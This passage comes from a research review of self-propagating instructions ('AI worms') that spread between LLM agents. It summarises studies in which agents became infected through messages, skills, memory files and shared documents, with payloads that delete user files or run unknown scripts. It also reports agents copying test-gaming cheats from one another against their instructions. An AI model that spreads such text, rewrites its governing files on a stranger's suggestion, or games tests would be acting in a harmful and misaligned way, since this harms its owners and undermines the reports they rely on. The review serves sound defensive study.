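Boudry and Friederich take their framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. A process is closer to the standard Darwinian case when copying is accurate but not perfect, changes are small, and traits come from a few parents instead of many sources. Boudry and Friederich add another dimension, direction by intelligent agents, which they consider the most important difference between AI development and ordinary evolution. Engineers foresee the effects of a change, borrow from competitors and sometimes start from scratch. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction, and by that standard current AI systems are domesticated. An animal that escapes and chooses its own mates has gone feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems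 competing and copying themselves without supervision would be dangerous.

Their argument concerns whole AI systems, which companies decide to release or withdraw. Even if a person wrote every word of a self-propagating instruction, it is feral by the same standard once agents pass it on without asking anybody, because no one controls its reproduction. The texts in the laboratory were domesticated, since the researchers decided which ones to keep. But domestication didn't make them tame, because they had been bred to spread, much as the dogs that Boudry and Friederich point to were bred to fight.

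They also have a useful test of when talk of selfish replicators explains anything. Breeders find floppy ears cute, which explains why cocker spaniels have them, so it adds nothing to say that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders by producing such ears. Similarly, if an attacker tries ten versions of a text and releases the best, the attacker's aims explain the wording. The comparison with selfish genes becomes useful if, after the release, copies change and compete with nobody choosing among them. Papadopoulos and colleagues produced their texts by directed rewriting and testing, and 20 hops without an editor only modified them. On that evidence, self-propagating texts are currently mostly the product of design.

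The dispute continues. Pilgrim and colleagues cite warnings about AI evolution, including 2026 papers by Müller and coauthors and by Ramsey and Tao. They also cite a further reply by Boudry. They present their experiment as data for a debate that had been mostly theoretical on both sides.

### No genome, and hosts that people can replace

In genetics, an element is selfish because it is in conflict with other parts of the same organism. Genes elsewhere in the genome benefit from silencing a distorter, because they can reach the next generation only through that organism's offspring. *Forced Evolution in Silico by Artificial Transposons and their Genetic Operators* (2009) describes a fairly close counterpart in computer science, genetic algorithms with artificial transposons that are part of the candidate solution the algorithm keeps or discards.

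An agent has no such genome. Its files don't mutate in ways that silence one another, and a note about formatting gains nothing when a malicious note disappears. The harm falls on the owner, whose work goes undone, and the owner or developer has to notice it before either can act. Biologists can expect a harmful genetic element to create selection for suppressors, but we can't assume that an instruction will prompt a similar response when its damage is hard to notice.

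Instructions do face some competition inside an agent, since it has a limited number of turns. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw infected agents get sidetracked by leftover project files and fail to pass the text on. That protects the next agent only by accident, since the files would distract an agent from a useful reminder just as well.

Developers can also replace every host at once, which has no equivalent in a wild species. A company that runs all the agents can wipe their files overnight, which is a strong objection to any forecast of long coevolution inside a single company's product. The objection is weaker where the agents belong to thousands of people, because no one can reset them together. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once much of a network is infected, owners would have to reset most infected agents simultaneously or the text could recolonise the rest. Changing the model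 without cleaning the files may not be enough, because the new model will read what the old one wrote.

### A gene or an infection

Infectious disease offers a simpler comparison than genes do. In the gene model, a host that loses a fifth of its offspring passes on a fifth fewer copies. An agent passes on copies by sending messages, so it can do its job badly and still pass on just as many. Suppose an infected agent contacts ten clean agents before its owner resets it, and each has a 20% chance of becoming infected. The agent then infects two others on average, even if the payload ruins half its work, as long as the owner doesn't notice. If the owner notices and resets the agent after four contacts, the average falls to 0.8 and the text dies out.

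An epidemic model is better than the formula for a distorter at predicting whether a particular text will spread. The evolutionary view is still needed, because pathogens also evolve, and the two views conflict only if the epidemic model assumes a fixed text. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) models information that changes as it spreads through a network. *Cognition spaces* (2026) proposes a model of memes, or units of culture, in mixed populations of people and language models. In this model, a meme's fitness equals its transmissibility, and each meme can mutate into others, most likely similar ones.

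Genetics adds an account of who benefits from suppression, what they give up for it, and why it might fail to appear. In a basic epidemic model, resistance is a given number.

### *Persona Parasitology* and its test

Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* (2026) applies the study of parasites to "spiral" personas, AI characters that people described as spreading between users and chatbots. Douglas argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona can therefore be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it spreads aggressively. Likewise, an infected agent's good intentions are not evidence that the instruction it forwards is safe.

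Douglas's main claim is about virulence, the harm a parasite does to its host. A parasite that spreads through long, close contact loses out if it disables its host early, while one that can survive outside the host depends less on the host's health. Douglas therefore expects personas that keep up a private relationship with one user to be fairly mild, and personas that get users to post widely to be more harmful. Personas that spread by getting into the training data of later models could harm users the most and still spread, since a user only has to upload the text once. When AIs infect each other directly, there is no selection against harm to humans.

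That last step seems too strong for agents with owners. An owner who sees damage can switch the agent off, so visible harm to the owner still limits spread, though harm to strangers may not. The experiments also suggest a different mechanism. In the tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, harmful payloads spread less well than harmless ones, as one might expect from a theory of virulence, but this was mostly because models refused them, not because the hosts had become too damaged to send messages.

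Douglas lists four ways in which the parasite comparison could fail:

- The patterns can recombine freely, so distinct strains may not hold together.
- Language models can reason about what will spread, whereas parasites can't plan.
- Developers replace models within months, which may drive lineages extinct or favour patterns that work on any model.
- People control the training, the models and the platforms, and can change the environment while the patterns are adapting to it.

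The post also predicts that strains will specialise in particular routes within about a year, and it sets late 2026 as the date for checking this. Features that help transmission should persist, while decorative ones such as spirals drift. If AI companies suppress the personas, evasive versions should appear within months. Harm should split into very mild and very severe cases, though Douglas is least sure of this prediction. If the personas still show the same behaviour and style and attract the same kind of people in late 2026, that counts against strong selection. Finding single personas that use several routes at once would count against the usefulness of parasitology here.

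One commenter attributes the personas to simple habits that training gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, and observes that new cases seemed to stop appearing in large numbers when that model was withdrawn. If so, the test is undermined, because there were too few hosts and generations for specialised strains to form, and their absence is weak evidence about selection. Douglas anticipated this, and conceded that parasitology would then be of little use for forecasting.

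Another commenter objects that these entities come from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training, and that copying weights introduces no errors for selection to act on. This is a fair point about models, but it doesn't apply to the texts, which do change as they pass from one reader to the next.

A third reply, again about foresight, is that an AI can improve a message directly, without waiting for selection, if it can predict how the target will react. Douglas answered that most cultural change falls between blind selection and careful design. For example, people kept food preparation methods that worked without knowing why. Similarly, any one model's reasoning may cover only a small part of what is possible, and selection among many semi-random attempts could find the rest. Douglas was very unsure about this, and it remains the main point on which the genetic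 and designed-attack views disagree.

### Predictions on which the views differ

The table shows each view in its simple form. In the genetic view, copies change and compete without an editor, and harm to hosts reduces the number of copies. In the epidemic view, the text stays fixed. In the designed-attack view, an author, who may be a person or a model, makes the important changes.

| What to observe | Genetic view | Epidemic view | Designed-attack view |
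|---|---|---|---|
| Copies after many hops without an editor | Some spread better than the original. | They spread about as well as the original. | They spread no better. Improvements arrive with new releases. |
| Family tree of the wording | Many intermediate versions, with a few branches taking over. | Nearly identical copies. | Separate clusters, one for each author or release. |
| Harm to the host | It slows spread even if nobody finds the cause, because owners run fewer copies of agents that work badly. | It slows spread only if it shortens the time in which a host passes on copies. | It reflects the attacker's aim, even where another payload would spread better. |
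| After a new defence | Altered descendants of existing texts get through, sooner where more copies are circulating. | Spread stops once the reproduction number is below one, and doesn't resume. | New texts appear soon after attackers learn of the defence, however few copies are circulating. |
| Where the texts turn up | Wherever agents with different owners mix. | Wherever infected agents often meet clean ones. | Mostly around valuable targets. |

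The last row hardly separates the genetic view from the epidemic one, because mixing between owners also brings infected agents into contact with clean ones. Finding more self-propagating instructions on busy agent networks would not specifically support the comparison with selfish genes. The family tree is more informative, and researchers could reconstruct it from dated copies in real systems without breeding new texts. They would also need to know which account sent each copy, because an attacker who has a model reword every message would leave a trail of small changes that looks much like descent.

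## What is copied: exact text, ideas and habits

A family tree of wordings can trace only exact or near-exact copies. Agents can also restate an idea in their own words, pick up a preference that no message states, or adopt a habit they see in another agent's work. Such an idea, preference or habit counts as a self-propagating instruction only if it makes the new host pass it on again.

### Two tests and how a judge scored them

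Papadopoulos and colleagues tested two kinds of payload. The belief payloads promoted concern for whales, the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country (China, the United States or Germany) or the supremacy of AI over humans. The action payloads made an agent create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, label files that a programmer saved to a project's history, delete files from the user's home folder, or run an installation script from an unknown source.

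The researchers first tried the beliefs on the six-agent programming team, in which one agent started with the payload. The judge model scored each of the other agents' final memory files from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. The researchers had also tried judging the full transcripts and questioning the agents afterwards, but found those results noisy.

In the whale runs, an agent that retold the story it had heard and asked others to pass it on scored only 1. To score 3, it had to take up the cause itself, for instance by adding its own arguments or planning a conservation tool. This scale measures belief reasonably well but copying poorly. The story can spread through agents that forward it without caring about whales, but the judge wouldn't count them as infected. It would count an agent that became devoted to whales, even though the story would spread no further if that agent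 told nobody.

The second test, a chain of brief meetings, measures copying better. Each agent had its own isolated computer with two files. The memory file started empty. The other file, which the software inserted into the system prompt, described the agent's character and goals and started with OpenClaw's default text. Two agents met for one session, in which each had ten turns and they could exchange messages or ignore each other. The software then wiped their context, so a payload could reach the next session only through files.

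For the action payloads, a judge model classified the new agent as infected if its files contained both the payload and instructions likely to make the agent spread it in its next session. The researchers dropped the uninfected agents and paired the infected ones with a fresh batch. They kept the number of meetings per hop fixed because simulating a text that spread well would otherwise soon have required more agents than they could run.

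This design makes it fairly easy for a text to survive many hops. With 20 meetings per hop, a text that infects one in five new agents has about a 99% chance of infecting at least one. The same text would die out if each host met only four clean agents. The infection rate therefore matters more than the number of hops.

### Drift over ten hops

To study drift, the researchers let an agent continue to the next hop if its files would lead it to spread anything, even if the original idea was gone. They separately measured how much of the idea remained by asking infected agents questions meant to bring it out and having a judge score the answers.

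The researchers began with the texts they had developed for the six-agent team. The texts for AI supremacy and German dominance failed to infect even the first new agent, and the whale text rarely got past a few hops. The other three survived all ten hops, but the agents' answers showed little of the original idea, and less as the chain went on. Texts they developed for the chain itself did better, and some kept their idea mostly intact. Many others kept it over two hops and lost it later, but still infected new agents about as often as before.

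In one chain, a text about the rights of AI systems lost its claims about rights, and later agents only urged one another to take the next agent seriously. In another, a text about American dominance turned into one about the operating system and processor that the agents ran on. Papadopoulos and colleagues found two causes of these changes. New agents merged the payload with the default text in their goals file, which told them to be helpful, and agents that restated a message in their own words tended to shorten it and make it more acceptable.

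The rule for continuing explains much of this result, because each hop removed agents that wouldn't spread anything but kept agents that had lost the idea. Genes decay similarly once they stop affecting reproduction, because selection no longer removes the damaged versions. Someone who wanted to spread a belief would have failed in these chains. But a paraphrase that still gets its reader to pass it on is a self-propagating instruction, even if it is no longer the one that started the chain.

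When a text got agents to copy it word for word, its idea or action survived many hops. The researchers compare such texts to a quine, a computer program that prints its own source code. The action payloads mostly spread this way. Their infection rate fell slightly at the second hop, mainly because the payload merged with the default goals file, and then stayed roughly constant.

### How much error a text can survive

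Suppose an infected agent produces R new copies on average, and a fraction q of them still work. The number of working copies grows only if Rq is greater than 1. If the text has L parts that must all survive, and each part has a probability u of being lost at each hop, then:

q = (1 − u)^L

With R = 2 and a 5% chance of losing each part, a text with 13 essential parts can just sustain itself, and one with 14 dies out. If the chance of loss is 1%, the limit is 68 parts. Biologists call this limit an error threshold. A text can keep spreading after it loses an inessential part, even if that part is its idea.

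Errors also create variation. The researchers counted the six-word sequences that late copies in the 20-hop runs shared with the originals, and found lasting changes in only two of the four action payloads. The installation text lost much of its wording, but a remaining portion kept spreading. Copies of the advertising text split into two groups, one fairly close to the original and one with almost nothing in common with it.

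The late versions that infected more fresh agents than their originals came from these same two texts. This is consistent with exact copying protecting a text but also stopping it from improving. With only four texts, though, it could easily be a coincidence.

Older experiments on the "telephone game", in which each model rewrites the previous one's text, suggest that copying errors occur unevenly. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), a story passed through 50 agents stayed the same for a while, changed, then stayed the same again. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly used repeated translation, found that small distortions accumulate. Stricter instructions reduced these distortions, and so did controlling the temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its words.

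*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that errors in rewriting move texts towards "attractors", which are properties that a model tends to give a text regardless of the original. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. This complicates the comparison with genes, because if a model turns many different texts into the same one, the similarity of the late copies comes from the model and isn't evidence of a common ancestor.

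In an extreme case, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues repeatedly fed small models their own output (*Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*). A Qwen model with half a billion parameters began repeating itself exactly after a median of 13 steps, and TinyDolphin, a model twice that size, after 21. The much larger Mistral 7B lasted 191 steps on average and tended to repeat the same meaning in different words.

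Stenzel and colleagues call the repeated texts self-replicating, and each one did lead the model to produce another like it. But the software fed every output back in, and the small models' repeated texts were mostly polite offers of help, which chat models write anyway. An experiment shows that agents have inherited something only if different originals lead to different late copies. Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains at least partly meet this condition, because even the texts that had lost their idea remained recognisably different from one another.

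### The "viral persona"

Many of the texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues developed, especially the belief payloads, shared an odd style that the researchers call the "viral persona". They used words such as resonance, echo and frequency, and were often written as protocols. They dwelt on consciousness and on surviving memory loss, imitated engineering jargon, or described agents as nodes in a network moving towards a great unity.

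This language may be common because of the model that wrote the texts, not because it infects agents. Kimi K2.5, a language model, wrote and revised nearly all the candidate texts, and the researchers caution that their search method therefore shaped the results. When the same model wrote new texts without selection, themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of them, compared with 99% of the selected texts. Science-fiction talk of nodes appeared in 86% of the unselected texts and 79% of the selected ones. The great unity appeared in 50% of the unselected texts but only 14% of the selected ones.

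The request had suggested some of the themes. Consciousness and persistence fell to 53% when the researchers removed mentions of wiped memory from the request. Four other models also produced most of the themes when asked for such texts, while Llama 3.3 mostly did not.

Belief payloads usually spread less after the researchers had a model rewrite them without the themes, and the drop was largest for harmful ones. But one rewritten text spread better than its original, and the themes made no consistent difference for action payloads. In two open models, the researchers also strengthened the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes themed texts from plain ones, and the models then contacted other agents more often. They note that the themed texts may also have contained more forceful requests to spread them, in which case the pattern would reflect those requests as well as the style.

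So this kind of language on a real network would be weak evidence that texts had spread from agent to agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that similar themes appear in the personas that users reported meeting in chatbots, and in a model's conversations with itself.

### Preferences that no message states

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues found in *Thought Virus* (2026) that a message can change an agent's preferences without mentioning them. They arranged six agents in a chain, each writing to the next and all running the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The first agent's system prompt instructed it to love a certain three-digit number, and the user asked it to spread that love. The researchers had chosen numbers that happen to make this model more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite. They discarded the conversations in which an agent named the animal, which were under 1% of the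 total.

The researchers then asked every agent for its favourite animal 200 times per conversation. For comparison, they ran the same conversations about random numbers. The chosen numbers made the first agent name lions 427 times as often as a model that had had no conversation, but random numbers also raised the rate considerably, so the comparison was essential for isolating the effect of the chosen numbers. Compared with random numbers, the chosen numbers raised the rate about 20-fold in the first agent, sixfold in the second and twofold in the sixth.

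The researchers tested ten animals. The chosen numbers had a significant effect for nearly all the animals in the first three agents, for six in the fourth, five in the fifth and three in the sixth.

In a shorter chain of three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues used numbers that made the model slightly more or less truthful on questions about common misconceptions. The average difference in accuracy between the two sets of numbers was 1.0 percentage points in the first agent and 0.4 in the third, so a very small effect reached agents that had never seen the first agent's instructions. Talking about any of these numbers had a larger effect, reducing accuracy from 78.7% to between 71% and 74%.

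This doesn't meet the definition of a self-propagating instruction. The agents passed on the number because the user had told the first one to promote it and the software required each agent to write an order to the next. Liking lions gave them no reason to mention the number. The preference was a side effect of an openly stated message, and an agent running a different model could repeat the number without picking up the preference. A hidden disposition would qualify if it made agents more likely to send the messages that carry it, but the researchers didn't test one that did.

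In these chains, the preference also typically weakened from one agent to the next. Copied text need not weaken this way, because an agent that receives an exact copy can pass it on at full strength, however many hops the text has made.

### Habits that spread through shared work

Agents can also learn from one another to break a rule, without anyone asking them to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments on cheating with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Vaid registered the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. Most of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

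Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which any correct solution would fail. Under their instructions, agents could not write code just to satisfy the tests, and had to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish. An agent could therefore pass the faulty test only by cheating, while honest agents failed it or reported it. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, where the software usually labelled code that passed the tests as accepted.

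| Situation | Agents that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| First round in a team, with the record still empty | 33% | 7% of agents working alone |
| An accepted cheat in the record | 94% | 4% with only honest work in the record |
| A new problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% | 32% after seeing an empty record |
| A new problem for a fresh agent with only the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% when the first agent had seen an empty record |
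| Networks of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% | 2% with no cheating neighbour |

Some agents cheated without any example to copy. Vaid traced most of this cheating to one sentence, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence.

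The 94% comes from live teams, where a problem that tempts one agent probably tempts its teammates too. Vaid made a fairer comparison in an experiment by putting the cheats into the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, apparently both by showing agents a method that worked and by suggesting that it was allowed. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the rate to 68%. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

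In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the agents copied a method rather than exact text. The cheats contained no instruction to pass them on, but an agent that adopts the method submits its own cheat, and the software puts it in the record for the next agent to read. While agents are working on the same problem, this cycle meets all three requirements for a self-propagating instruction. It largely broke down when a fresh agent started a new problem with only the previous agent's notes. The cheating rate was then just seven percentage points above the comparison group's.

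The evidence for spread through large networks is weaker. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% over three rounds, but on the other, no agent copied the planted cheater. Some agents may also have cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

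Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that cheating can outlast the agent that started it. The original cheaters were small models that had learned during training to tamper with the software that runs the tests. At each later hop, a clean agent received several of the previous agent's passing submissions, honest or not. These examples came from other problems, so the habit carried over between problems. This differs from Vaid's result with notes, probably because tampering with the test software works on any problem, whereas code that produces one particular wrong answer is useless elsewhere.

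Hu and colleagues derive a condition for a rare cheat to become more common. Suppose each agent sees k examples, and has a probability θ of cheating successfully if exactly one of them is a cheat. Let u be the probability that it passes honestly when it has seen no cheats. From one hop to the next, the share of cheats among the passing submissions is multiplied by about:

R = kθ/u

With five examples and θ = 0.1, R is 0.63 if an agent solves 80% of problems honestly, and cheating dies out. If it solves only 25% honestly, R is 2 and cheating spreads. The difference comes from dilution, since each honest solution that passes takes a place among the next agent's examples.

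The experimental results were consistent with this. Honest solutions generally diluted the cheats on the full set of problems, but on hard problems cheating persisted in several chains, and in those running Gemini 3.1 Pro one kind of cheat became more common from hop to hop. Comments justifying the cheat also became more frequent and more persuasive in the agents' code.

Code from the sixth hop of one such chain then influenced other models more than the original cheater's code had. After failing at their first attempt, agents running Qwen3-235B cheated 83% of the time when shown five examples from the sixth hop, compared with 16% for the original source. Part of this increase may come from better programming rather than from repeated copying, since Gemini wrote the later code and a much smaller model wrote the original.

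## Memory files, shared stores and skill libraries as carriers

A self-propagating instruction that arrives in a message can spread only during one session, unless the agent saves it. A copy in a file can spread whenever an agent reads the file, even if the agent never hears from the sender again. Similarly, a virus has to infect each new host, whereas a cell copies a transposable element in its chromosomes along with the rest of its DNA.

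In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) describe a dangerous sequence in which an agent writes a stranger's text to a file, later reads it back, and acts on it while it can still send messages or change files. Security engineers usually restrict writing to prevent tampering and restrict reading to protect secrets. Zha and Wang argue that reading is the more dangerous step for an agent, because saved text has no effect until it returns to the model's context.

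They also removed permissions in one agent framework. When the agent couldn't send messages, the text stayed in its files but couldn't reach other agents. The text could still spread between agents that weren't allowed to write files, but it didn't last. A text that can both spread through messages and persist in files can survive while its host agent has no contact with other agents.

Carriers differ in who writes the copy, what causes an agent to read it, and how much authority the agent gives it:

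| Carrier | Who writes the copy | When an agent reads it | Authority it tends to have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | The infected agent | On arrival | That of a colleague or stranger |
| Store of past emails | Software that saves all incoming mail | When a search finds it relevant to a new email | That of background material |
| Governing file | The infected agent | At the start of every session | That of the developer's instructions |
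| Scheduled task file | The infected agent | Whenever the software wakes the agent to check for work | That of a user's request |
| Ordinary notes | The infected agent | When the agent chooses to open them | That of a reminder |
| Shared document | An infected assistant, during work its user requested | When another user asks an assistant to read it | That of material for the task |
| Tool library | An agent that imitates a stored tool | When a new task resembles the tool's description | That of a working example |

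### Two demonstrations from 2024

The earliest of these experiments used a store that the agents didn't manage. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built Morris II to spread between email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation. These assistants save documents in a searchable store and add the most relevant ones to the model's context before it writes. If one of the retrieved documents was an infected email, the assistant could copy it into a new email, together with private information from its context. The recipient's software then saved that email too.

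*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the test, which used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five emails from an infected assistant compromised a new assistant. No user had to open an attachment or click a link, but the software had to save, retrieve and process the infected email automatically. The experiment showed that such a worm was feasible in a laboratory, but it gave no evidence that one was spreading through public email.

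In Morris II, the software saved the incoming infected email to the store, and the model later wrote the outgoing copy. The email stayed inactive in the store unless a search retrieved it, and it spread only if the model then followed its instructions.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) found that the spread of infectious text depended on how important a model rated it. They simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. Each agent had a private memory, from which the software retrieved three entries at a time, ranked by importance, relevance and how recently the agent had used them. The model rated the infectious text's importance at only 1.94 out of 10 on average, so the software retrieved other memories instead, and the infection disappeared after three turns. When the text received the top rating, it reached every agent by turn 4.7 on average in a town of 10,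 and by turn 6.3 in a town of 20.

Lee and Tiwari's other experiment used direct messages. Agents with different jobs handled a user's request one after another, and the first agent read an infected email, web page or PDF. The researchers used 360 pairs of requests and attacks to compare text that copied itself with text that didn't. When every agent could see the whole message history, copying raised the success rate by about 14% for GPT-4o and tripled it for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When agents saw only part of the history, the text that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent.

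A complete message history is effectively a shared store. Every agent sees the original text, so its spread depends less on self-copying. When agents could see only part of the history, the chain broke if any agent failed to reproduce the text, and the self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often. Both of Lee and Tiwari's experiments used only OpenAI models that are now old, and in the towns they infected the first agent by replacing its instructions.

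### Files that govern the agent

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies the files that tell an agent how to behave, rather than a searchable memory. It describes an informal ranking in OpenClaw, in which the files that set an agent's personality and operating rules have the most authority, followed by installed skills (packages of instructions and code for particular jobs) and then memory files. The default setup doesn't enforce this ranking, so an agent can read a suggestion in a chat or an installed skill and write it into its own operating rules, which gives the suggestion far more authority in the next session.

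The researchers first posted the work in March 2026 under the name ClawWorm, with 1,800 trials. The current version has 2,250. They ran unmodified OpenClaw agents on one machine, with separate files and a simulated chat channel between them. The text reached a new agent as a link to a web page, as a skill from a public marketplace, or in full in a message. The researchers ran 50 trials for each combination of these three routes, three payloads and five models. A trial succeeded only if the new agent saved the text in its operating rules, ran the payload after a restart, and passed the text on during a routine exchange.

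Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. Skills were the most effective route, at 82%, compared with 55% for full messages and 51% for web links. Repeated attempts also helped. An infected agent could try to convert the same target up to three times, with up to eight conversational turns per attempt. On first attempts alone, the five models' average success rate was 46%.

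In each of 90 further trials, the researchers restarted an infected agent five times. The saved text was still in the file at the end of every trial, and the payload ran after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. Whether the text persists probably depends on the model. When Papadopoulos and colleagues put a self-propagating text in the governing file of an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent deleted it and warned the other agent.

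Zhang and colleagues also ran 90 chains of up to five hops. Chains that used skills lasted 4.8 hops on average, those that used web links 4.1, and those that used full messages 3.0. In the message chains, the instructions became vaguer and less authoritative as each agent wrote them out again, while the skill and the web page stayed the same. The chain tests used MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models, so other models would probably have produced shorter chains.

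With Kimi-K2.5, 65% of agents saved the self-propagating instructions and 55% passed them on, but only 48% ran the payload. Some agents therefore spread the instructions without doing the harm that might have led an owner to notice.

To see whether the problem was specific to OpenClaw, the researchers adapted the text for Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework. In 60 trials with MiniMax-M2.5, the skill route succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 91% on OpenClaw. Hermes loads only a short description of each skill at the start of a session, and the agent must request the rest, so a copy stored in a skill has no effect until the agent opens that skill.

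These rates come from conditions that favoured spread. The chat channel had no unrelated messages to distract the agents, as a busy network would, and no people who might have objected when one agent asked another to rewrite its rules. The agents also ran with default settings. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread and a lower success rate per hop in real use.

### Why automatic reading matters

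The chain experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of carriers. Of the infected agents, 88% had saved the text in the file that the software loads into the system prompt, and the other 12% had saved it in an ordinary file.

| Where the infected agent kept the copy | It infected the next agent | It failed to pass the text on | The next agent didn't accept the text |
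|---|---|---|---|
| Governing file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Ordinary file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents with the copy in their governing file passed it on 77% of the time, and 71% of those attempts succeeded. Agents with the copy in an ordinary file passed it on 32% of the time, and about 55% of those attempts succeeded. If the second group had tried as often as the first, with its own success rate unchanged, it would have infected about 42% of new agents, closing about two thirds of the gap in infection rates between the groups.

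The agents chose where to save the text. An agent that avoided changing its governing file may also have saved a weaker version of the text, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the file. An experiment that put identical copies in both places would show how much of the difference is due to the file.

An ordinary file can also do harm, because it can last for many sessions, while the experiment gave each infected agent only one in which to infect another. If an agent had an independent 17% chance of infecting another in each session, it would have a 61% chance of infecting at least one in five sessions. The real figure could be lower, because an agent that overlooks a note once may keep overlooking it.

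Zha and Wang's results, posted in May 2026, seem at first to contradict this comparison. They analysed the source code of three agent frameworks, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes, and found 31 files or similar carriers whose contents could return to a model's context. Five returned in the system prompt and 26 in the user prompt, where a person's request normally goes. Agents obeyed text from the user prompt more often than text from the system prompt. Zha and Wang suggest that models treat text in the user prompt as a direct order and give it more weight because it comes just before their reply.

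The two results are compatible. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared a file that the software always loaded with files that an agent could ignore, while Zha and Wang compared two places where software can load a file. Together they suggest that automatic loading matters a great deal, and that the system prompt may not be the most dangerous place to load a file. The second point is much less certain, because Zha and Wang describe compliance for the two positions only as "high" or "lower", without giving rates.

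Zha and Wang were most concerned about scheduled task files. Some frameworks wake an agent at regular intervals to check such a file for unfinished work. If the file contains a copy of the self-propagating instructions, the agent can carry them out and post them to a shared channel without anyone contacting it. In each framework, a single message started a chain that infected three agents, and another three-agent chain crossed from one framework to another without any changes to the text. Zha and Wang report that agents running GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied 100% of the time. They don't say how many trials they ran, so the study is better evidence that a text can cross frameworks than of how often it would.

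### Documents passed between private assistants

Instructions can spread between agents that have no direct contact if their owners exchange files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) simulated groups of people who each had a personal assistant. The assistants had private memories and couldn't message one another. They read, wrote and edited documents only when their own users asked.

The researchers planted one infected document in each group. To spread beyond the first assistant that read it, the text had to enter that assistant's memory and stay there until the user asked for an unrelated piece of writing. The assistant then had to include the text in the new document, and a second assistant had to read that document and save the text to its own memory. All contact between assistants came through people, who meant to share only their work.

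The researchers tested 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, running each group twice on each of four models. They distinguished assistants that remembered only the attacker's goal, such as promoting a product, from those that also remembered enough of the instructions to spread it, and only the latter are hosts of a self-propagating instruction.

| Model | Assistants that remembered the goal | Assistants that also remembered how to spread it | Runs in which the goal travelled at least four hops |
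|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 76% |

The hop counts include the infection from the planted document. Many chains, especially those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stopped only because the simulation ended.

In 12 larger runs, each with 30 people and three planted documents, the text reached between 60% and 100% of assistants, and the longest chains were eight hops. These percentages are partly a result of the design, because the researchers arranged the work so that at least two documents could carry the text to every assistant. This may not be true of a typical office.

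The main obstacle to spread was that infected assistants often left the text out of what they wrote. Largely for this reason, only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected. When a clean assistant did read an infected document, it adopted the goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A few widely read assistants did most of the spreading. In the larger runs, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific fifth caused 69% of transmissions.

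Documents also preserved the text while it wasn't spreading. In one run, a single document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Counting the assistants those 14 then infected, it accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. In another case, spread stopped for more than 20 steps and resumed when someone's assistant read an old document. In this respect the text resembles Douglas's parasites that can survive outside a host. The researchers note that wiping an infected assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, because the next infected document it reads can infect it again.

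The main results depend heavily on a service run by the attacker. Infected assistants sent their new documents to this service, which inserted a complete copy of the text and returned them. The assistants still had to remember the goal and use the service, but they didn't have to reproduce the whole text accurately. In tests without the service, 21% of assistants became full hosts. The text infected a first assistant in 38% of runs, a second in 30% and a third in 12%.

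They ran that version on a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and searched less for an effective text, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing the service. For the main tests, they had developed a separate text for each model. For another model, Grok 4.6, they stopped the search because of its cost before finding a text that spread reliably. The results therefore show what can happen after considerable preparation, but they don't measure how likely an ordinary malicious document is to spread.

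### Agents that imitate stored tools

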